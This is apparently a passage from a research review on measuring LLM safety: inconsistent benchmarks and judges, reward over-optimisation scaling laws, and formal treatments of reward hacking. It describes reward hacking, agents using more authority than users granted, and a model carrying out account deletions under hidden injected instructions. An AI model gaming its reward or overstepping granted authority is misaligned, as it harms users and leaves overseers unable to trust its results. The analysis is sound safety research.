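Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, looked for reversals in models that ordinary users might adapt. They used four open chat models, two from the Llama family (one and eight billion parameters) and two from Qwen3 (four and eight billion). They fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets: general instructions, school mathematics, two kinds of science question, and true-or-false reading comprehension. After each of five passes through the data,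 they gave the model 1,840 harmful requests from four public collections. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful, and the judge model supplied with the SORRY-Bench collection judged whether they complied with the request.

The clearest reversal involved the eight-billion-parameter Llama model after training on school mathematics. Its final rate of harmful answers was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, another of the four collections. The researchers plotted these rates but did not tabulate them. Llama Guard judged both sets of answers, so whether fine-tuning seemed to make the model safer depended only on the prompts. Harmfulness generally fell on both benchmarks as training went on, so developers using either one would have chosen a similar saved copy of the model, but they would have reached opposite conclusions about whether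 to fine-tune at all.

Changing the judge could also reverse a trend. For the smallest Llama model, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes, while the share of compliant answers rose overall. The judges were applying different standards, and both may have been right, since an answer can comply with a bad request without containing anything dangerous. The two scores agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because small models produce more answers that are hard to judge.

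In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured reversals of this kind in OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers on two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The figures are percentages of unsafe answers.

| OLMo 3 version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
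|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised training | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised training | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Base model trained only on mathematics rewards | 35.1 | 39.2 |

The benchmarks agree on every large difference. Both rank the two Instruct versions safest, the two Think (reasoning) versions next and the other two far behind. But they disagree on two close comparisons. Training on mathematics rewards appears to make the base model 3.9 points safer on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points less safe on AILuminate. The final Think model is 1.3 points safer than its supervised predecessor on SORRY-Bench and 1.5 points less safe on AILuminate. Each model answered each prompt only once, so both disagreements may be due to chance. The results therefore give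 little guidance to a developer choosing between two similar versions, which is a more likely choice than one between a finished model and its base.

### Answers that are not really answers

Some of the largest changes that Vishnubhotla and colleagues recorded were probably not changes in safety. ARC, one of the science datasets, trains models to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Some models trained on it also answered harmful requests with a single letter. These replies contained nothing dangerous, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent for the four-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent for the eight-billion-parameter one.

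Rankings become unreliable in this situation because the judge's error rate depends on the model. This dependence can also distort the assessment of a safety method. SafeLoRA restricts fine-tuning to changes that should preserve a model's safe behaviour. With SafeLoRA, the smaller Qwen model was almost as accurate on ARC (85.9 per cent against 86.9), and its measured harmfulness was 5.8 per cent. A developer might credit the method with a 43-point improvement in safety, though some of that gain probably came from replies that the judge could read properly.

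Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, in their case the old GPT-2, and it rises when answers stop making sense. In their data, measured harmfulness tended to rise with perplexity. The check takes little compute and would have caught this problem, but it wouldn't catch fluent answers that a judge scores incorrectly.

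### Running the same evaluation again

Even the same benchmark and judge can give different results on a second run. In an earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, much the same group (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation. They produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from a small Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, and tested them on the 440 basic SORRY-Bench prompts. When they tested the same model five times, with the usual random sampling of words, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

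They also repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. After four passes through Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, one Llama model complied with 73 per cent of harmful requests and another with 82 per cent. Someone comparing one run with a safety method to one run without it could easily mistake a nine-point difference caused by the seed for an effect of the method.

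The broader finding held for every seed. Fine-tuning on either of two human-oriented instruction datasets substantially raised compliance in both models. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the wording more random, increased the average score of the Llama models but made no clear difference to the Mistral ones, so even this routine setting could alter a close ranking between the two families.

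Fraser and colleagues also scored the replies to hate-speech requests for toxicity. As fine-tuning continued, the Mistral model's replies became more toxic on average and more variable. The Llama model complied more often, but the toxicity of its compliant replies changed much less. A count of compliant answers does not distinguish a mild reply from a vicious one, and that difference could matter more to a developer than a few points of random variation.

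### Rewording the rules

The judge's instructions are another part of the metric. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, then reworded the policy. The rewrites changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three people compared each rewrite with the original in six respects, such as the force of a prohibition and the set of exceptions. The main test included only rewrites that all three accepted as equivalent.

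For the medicine assistant, one version of the rules might forbid all dose figures "except the maximum printed on the package", and another might state the exception before the ban. A judge that follows the rules should reach the same verdict under both.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times to measure this background rate, then subtracted it. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The table's two columns for equivalent rewrites give the percentage of verdicts that flipped beyond the background rate, and the last column gives all flips.

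| Judge | Same prompt rerun | Exceptions moved | All equivalent rewrites | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about equally strongly to meaningful and meaningless changes. That seems overstated, because making the policy lenient flipped between 32 and 70.5 per cent of verdicts, all but one of them towards "safe", while equivalent rewrites flipped far fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no extra flips. Gemini's flip rate may be too low, however, because it often failed to return a readable verdict after a rewrite. Counting those failures as flips raises its rate from 7.6 to 26.6 per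 cent.

Flips are more worrying on clear cases. Under equivalent rewrites, these cases accounted for 18 to 43 per cent of all flips for the four smaller judges and 31 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe four times in a row, then called it safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. Moving an exception can make a different obligation stand out, so Weng and colleagues treat these shares as upper bounds. Without that kind of rewrite, the range for the smaller judges was still 15 to 34 per cent.

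Rewording the policies mostly preserved the ranking of cases, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. But 2.9 to 7.4 per cent of cases switched between pass and fail. A developer comparing two versions whose failure rates are three percentage points apart would therefore want to know that both were scored under exactly the same policy wording.

### Judges that keep their own standard

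A judge can also be too stable. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would adopt a definition of safety different from the one learned in training. They first removed the definition from the prompt. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the judges evidently didn't need it to reach their usual verdicts.

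The researchers then changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 per cent of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 per cent on average.

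The judges had understood the definitions better than this suggests. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same criteria but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels. Most judges could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, misjudged 15 to 45 per cent of prompts that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but permitted under that rule. The judges' prior training about safety interfered with their ability to follow the definitions in the prompt.

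These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed up to 70 per cent of their verdicts, but the two tests asked for different things. Weng and colleagues relaxed a threshold, and half of their main ASSEBench sample was deliberately made up of cases where strict and lenient human labels differed. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to call familiar dangers safe and harmless remarks unsafe. Judges may well follow a rule on borderline cases but not follow one that contradicts their training.

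A judge may override its rules even where they are explicit, which makes it harder to separate consistency from the choice of metric. This can produce a wrong ranking. For example, if one version of the medicine assistant states package doses, as the rules allow, and another refuses, a judge biased against dose figures will rank the second version higher, even if its prompt permits stating doses. Choosing the judge that agrees most often with humans may not help, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relation between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new definition.

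### Replacing the judge

Percentages of agreement between judges can be flattering. Suppose two judges each label 90 of 100 answers safe and they agree on 84. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most answers would get "safe" from both. Cohen's kappa, the κ of the previous section, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge that comes with SORRY-Bench reached a κ of 0.81 with human labels when its makers tested it.

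In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of judges reading the same cases agreed on 63 to 88 per cent of verdicts. If each judge had called half the cases unsafe, κ would range from 0.26 to 0.76. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change the measurement slightly or produce a nearly new one, depending on the pair.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, using general tasks instead of safety ones. They compared Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7 at 4 billion and 67.8 at 32 billion. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest model was slightly less accurate than the smallest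 (76.9 against 77.9 per cent). No step from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically reliable difference.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers in each comparison. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32.0 per cent of the time, and the newest MiniMax model 14.7 per cent. On PandaLM, the best judge reached a κ of 0.753 with human annotators, compared with 0.920 among the annotators. Asking the same judge several times helped little. A majority vote of five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Safety judges may behave differently, but none of these problems is specific to general tasks.

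A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which examples the developer used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge that rated software quality from 1 to 5 matched the reference score exactly on 80 per cent of the 15 code directories used to tune it. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15, the judge matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

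Overfitting to the small subset probably explains much of this drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers had scored 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, so some of the disagreements may be that model's mistakes. Wahi also reports that four rounds of rewriting the judge's criteria brought no improvement. Asking the judge for its explanation before its score, with the criteria unchanged, raised exact agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. The gain was five directories, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an evaluator who copied only the written criteria would have missed the change that produced it.

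### What refuse-or-comply scores leave out

All these comparisons assume that the metric measures roughly the right thing. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* objects that the usual refuse-or-comply score leaves out restraint when applied to AI agents. The score gives an agent credit for refusing a malicious request or carrying out a benign one, so it depends only on whether the agent refused and how someone labelled the request. Restraint requires that the authority an action a uses, auth(a), lie within the authority the user granted, A.

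Suppose a pharmacist asks the medicine assistant to update one patient's record. One version of the assistant opens only that record, while another uses a tool that can access all the pharmacy's files. Both comply with a benign request, so both receive full marks. The paper is right as a matter of logic, because a score that ignores authority cannot distinguish the two versions.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often agents overreach. If the models that refused malicious requests most reliably were also the most restrained, the usual score could still rank them correctly. The paper cites a study of undefended frontier models in ordinary use, which found that they used no more authority than necessary in fewer than 15 per cent of requests and abstained in fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases. With abstention that rare, counting refusals could reveal almost nothing about how the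 models differ in restraint. This is only one study, however, and it doesn't show how the models would have ranked on the two measures.

In another of the paper's examples, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents carried out harmful actions, such as deleting a user's account, in 78 per cent of attacks that lacked the usual warning words. The undefended model refused to delete the account. A refuse-or-comply score would register this failure if the test included such attacks, so the fault lies in the choice of prompts rather than the metric. Safety benchmarks that fail to predict the results of later training raise a similar problem.

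The criticism also applies to fewer evaluations than the paper implies. The rubrics in *RUBAS* include checks for forbidden tools, and the judges that Weng and colleagues tested read a record of the agent's actions and a written policy. Both could penalise the second version of the medicine assistant, provided someone had written down which files the pharmacist meant it to use. If nobody had, neither the training reward nor the evaluation would detect the overreach, even if the two were made to agree more closely.

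## What optimisation does to the agreement between two signals

The previous section compared metrics on fixed models or answers. During training, the reward stays fixed while the answers change, so two signals that agree at the start may later disagree. Training makes this more likely because it favours any answer that the reward scores too highly.

The effect appears even in best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, the winner is likely to be both better and luckier than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and error follow normal distributions, with variances V and W, an answer that scores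 x points above average is on average only x · V/(V + W) points better, which is half of x if the variances are equal.

Random error makes the score too optimistic, but true quality still rises as the score rises. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as optimisation continues. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data that trained the reward model, so it learned to prefer length. Beyond some point extra length stops helping, but the reward keeps rising. The starting model seldom writes answers that long, so comparing the two signals on that model's answers would not expose the error.

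### The 2022 over-optimisation laws

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimisation proceeds. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the truth. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model. The proxies represent the training reward, and the gold model represents the intended standard. The team optimised a GPT-3-type language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO.

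Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. R is zero for the starting model. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the optimisation method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers sampled.

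With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these results.

| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence | d | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers gives no more true reward than choosing the best of six, and at d = 4 the gain has fallen to zero. In the experiments, the proxy's score kept rising well past the peak, eventually roughly in proportion to d, so a developer watching only the training reward would have no warning that true reward was falling.

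The reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With the same invented values, the peak is at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400. The coefficients differ between methods, so this isn't a fair comparison, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve a model and to over-optimise it. A developer can therefore infer little about one method from a KL limit that is safe for the other. The formula also fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

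Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. When the optimised model had six billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less because it started from a higher score, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, models trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score for a given KL divergence, but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Replacing the reward model with a fresh one during training looks more promising in theory. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up, splitting a reinforcement learning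 run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final true reward by βd log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, four rounds would add about 0.7. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula and did not test it.

The experiment uses the gold model to define the truth, so it cannot measure the gap between what raters mark as better and what people want. The models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise caution in applying the laws to models that can.

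### Preference data as a limit on optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its notation, M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that training may move the model from its starting point.

Their theory treats training as a choice from a large stock of possible answers. The true reward of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting model chooses without regard to reward. Whoever selects the pairs for comparison knows neither the rewards nor which answers future prompts will need. Under these assumptions, the average gain in true reward over the starting model satisfies

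gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two ceilings, one of which comes from the KL budget. To reach a much higher average reward, the model has to concentrate on unusually good answers that the starting model rarely gives, which uses up the budget. An inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where true reward grows like the square root of the KL divergence.

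The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit any one prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the other answers, so on average no method can beat picking the best of those 2pM. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, and increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6 cannot raise the ceiling above 3.9 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget only to 8.3 and the ceiling to 4.1. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and they argue that a larger one risks over-optimisation.

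The theorem limits the gain from any method that learns from the comparisons, even if the labels are noisy, and a matching construction shows that some combination of data, starting model and reward gets within a constant factor of the limit. Although the warning above may suggest otherwise, the theorem doesn't prove that true reward falls beyond the recommended budget. In the matching construction, the reward is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so on average the two are equal whichever answers the model chooses. A larger budget may be wasted in that case, but it can't lower true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from rewards that are worse estimates. Real answers also resemble one another, so comparing two of them gives information about others. The theory represents this only crudely, through p.

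Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve based on log M, 80.3 per cent for one based on √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The log M curve fitted slightly better than the predicted one once the researchers added noise to the labels. For the two larger proxies, the predicted curve fitted better than log M in the noiseless tests. Returns to preference data clearly diminish fast, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

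These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. The researchers also sampled or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training it, and they used no human labels.

### When one reward can be hacked

The laws describe averages over particular experiments. A stricter question is whether a developer could ever find a training reward that is safe to maximise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two possible models, A and B, for which

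J₁(A) > J₁(B) but J₂(A) < J₂(B),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a model earns under the first and second reward. If no such pair of models exists, an improvement on one reward can never be a deterioration on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A training reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, since no increase in that reward can lower the owner's total. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Whether an omission is safe thus depends on the combined value of everything left out. A safety reward that omits several minor rules could fail in the same way.

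The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight possible ways to behave. The result is different for language models, which choose by probability and can mix behaviours in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such models, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every model identically or one of them gives every model the same value. This is because a model's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small shift in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. The problem remains even among models that nearly maximise the training reward.

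For a finite set of models, by contrast, there are always two rewards that differ in a meaningful way but never conflict. A developer who uses a safety judge to choose which of ten saved copies to release is working with a finite set, so an imperfect score might not misorder any of them. If the judge is used in training, which can move through a continuous range of models, the same score is almost certain to conflict with the intended standard somewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular score is safe for the ten copies, so the developer would still have to check.

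Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts every conflict, however small, including those between models that training would never reach. It also counts models with a low training reward and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to produce. So a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. The theorem rules out perfect agreement between two different signals, but a developer can still find out how much they disagree and how likely training is to reach the answers on which they disagree.

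### Agreement under the starting model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing a model before and after training. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the starting model did. One of the paper's simulations uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but self-driving cars trained on average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

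An invented case shows how high the correlation can be before such a failure. Suppose the medicine assistant starts with three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Unhelpful | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Reassuring but dangerous | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

The training reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98, and the training reward's average error is only 0.003. Yet a model that maximises the training reward without limit gives only dangerous answers. Its true reward falls from about 0.5 to −1. The best achievable true reward is 1, so the model's regret, which is its shortfall from that best result, is 2. A reward model can therefore pass a test on typical answers and still produce a bad model, because the test weights each error by how often it occurs before training, while training makes the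 answers that the reward model overrates common.

Fitting the reward on more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are linear in known features. The fitted reward converges on the true one as the number of comparisons grows, but a model trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A model trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

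Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If both gains are in standard deviations under the starting model, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in training reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. It is the average of P/Q − 1 over the trained model's behaviour, where P and Q are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to each behaviour. In the invented case, a model that always gives sound answers has a χ² of about 1, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.8 standard deviations (the actual gain is 1.0). For a model that always gives dangerous answers, χ² is 999 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain. The two models' KL divergences, 0.7 and 6.9, differ far less, so a KL penalty discourages the dangerous model less sharply than a χ² penalty would.

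For a training-reward gain of one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward as long as χ² stays below 1/(1 − r²). That limit is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. Better initial agreement lets the developer train further, but no correlation below 1 makes unlimited training safe. If an evaluation score replaces true reward, the same mathematics limits how far the two signals can diverge, but it doesn't show whether the evaluation measures safety.

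Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty cut it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is small compared with the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer could not do without a trustworthy evaluation.

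The choice of distance matters more for systems that take many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a trained controller could stay close to the starting one at each decision, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in individual decisions gave no improvement over the starting controller, but penalising changes in the situations the controller reached, such as glucose levels, gave a considerable one. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single message, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

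### Why overall accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually assess a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it prefers the answer that people preferred. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (ICLR 2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts regret. They made ten reward models of different quality by reversing different shares of the preference labels. They then paired the models, with each serving as the proxy in some pairs and the gold standard in others, and optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and PPO. Accuracy predicted regret only weakly, and reward models of similar accuracy led to very different amounts of over-optimisation.

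Accuracy was a better predictor when the test had more answers to each prompt, and on a fixed budget, adding answers worked better than adding prompts. Accuracy became a weaker predictor, particularly for PPO, when the test prompts were reworded so that they no longer matched those used in optimisation. A reward model's test score is therefore more informative when the test and optimisation share prompts, even if the judge and standard do not change.

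*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence more favourable to accuracy. It introduces a harder accuracy test, built from new human prompts, on which reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. It reports a high correlation between scores on this test and results in best-of-n sampling. For PPO, a high score was not enough on its own, because the match between the reward model and the model in training also mattered. The two findings are compatible, because a test can separate strong reward models from weak ones across a wide field without predicting which of two similar ones will fail under optimisation. Gehrmann also cites a 2025 study in which pessimistic assessments of reward models predicted later results better than average performance did, as one would expect if optimisation finds the worst errors.

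A developer could skip the accuracy test, train a model on the reward and assess the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and that the outcome depends on the algorithm, the model and other choices. If the training labels and the assessment both rely on people's approval, their failures will be correlated.

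Accuracy and correlation can also mislead because they usually pool many prompts, while best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21.0 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

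Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones, and the judge's scores often reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. These shares imply that agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random could therefore still reach an overall correlation of about 0.41. Such a judge would be useless as a reward under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which is the only part of the scores the judge gets right.

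Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67 per cent of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores them all the same, the choice is random and the chosen answer has an average quality of 0.74.

When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61.2 per cent of the possible improvement, against 21.1 per cent when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. Some of those pairs were easy, which inflates both figures, and direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that compared all four answers and accounted for the computation used. Easy examples can also make a judge seem better than it is. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82,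 although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The last column gives the percentage of the possible improvement that each judge achieved.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
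| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

Overall correlation exceeded within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranked the five judges in the same order as the improvement they achieved. A developer could therefore have used it to pick the best of these judges, but a correlation of about 0.5 does not mean that a judge is good enough to optimise against. Recalibrating the judges' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent on average but left the improvement from selection almost unchanged, because each judge's highest-scoring answer remained the same.

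None of these tests involved training a model on the judge's scores, though separate experiments have used LLM judges as rewards. Landesberg came closest to the conditions of GRPO in a pilot with 24 prompts, where all four answers to each prompt came from one model, as they would in GRPO. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best answer only 27.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and achieved 2.2 per cent of the possible improvement. The exact figures mean little with so few prompts, but answers from one model are probably more alike than answers from several, and therefore harder to rank.

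## Using one judge for both training and evaluation

A developer who wants to know whether training made a model safer has to rely on an evaluation score because, unlike the researchers in the over-optimisation experiments, they can't look up the true reward. The easiest way to get a score is to reuse the judge that supplied the training reward, since it is already running, it applies the developer's rules, and someone has presumably checked it. But training has just favoured answers that this judge scores too highly, so its score for the trained model will be too high.

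### A worked example

Let T be the true quality of an answer, R the training judge's score and E the evaluation judge's score, with

R = T + e₁ and E = T + e₂.

T and the two errors follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are unrelated to T but have a correlation of c with each other. If c is 0, the judges make unrelated mistakes, and if c is 1, they are effectively the same judge. The medicine assistant writes 16 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest R.

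The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. R has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.41, which means that the chosen answer has an average R of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. With equal variances, half of this score is real, as in the previous section, so the true gain is 1.25. The other 1.25 is luck in e₁. The evaluation score contains the true gain plus the part of that luck that e₂ shares, which is c × 1.25. The reported gain is therefore

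1.25 × (1 + c),

or 1.25, 1.87 and 2.50 when c is 0, 0.5 and 1. The developer keeps the same answer in all three cases, and only the report about it changes.

A better training judge or a worse training standard changes the answer. In the second row of the table, the variance of e₁ falls to 0.25. In the third row, the training judge scores against a standard that correlates at only 0.5 with the intended one.

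| Training judge | True gain | Reported gain, judge with unrelated errors | Reported gain, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| More accurate | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| Wrong standard | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.50 |

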